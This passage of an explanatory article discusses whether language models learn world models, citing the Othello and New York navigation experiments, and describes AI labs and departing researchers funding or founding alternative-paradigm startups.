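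Language models might also learn some of what the world-model startups are trying to build. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model formed an internal picture of the board, although nobody had shown it one. In a later experiment, transformer models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained impossible routes.

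Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI still needs one or two big ideas. An incumbent with that view has good reason to fund alternatives to the current approach, and the projects at Google, Meta and OpenAI suggest that incumbents do. It is unclear how much these companies spend on the projects, which may be serious attempts to lead the next paradigm or low-cost hedges against missing it.

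People are also leaving established labs to start new companies. LeCun left Meta, Silver left DeepMind, and Sutskever and Mira Murati, the founder of Thinking Machines, left OpenAI. Their companies have little experience as organisations, but the founders learned the old paradigm at the labs they now hope to overtake.
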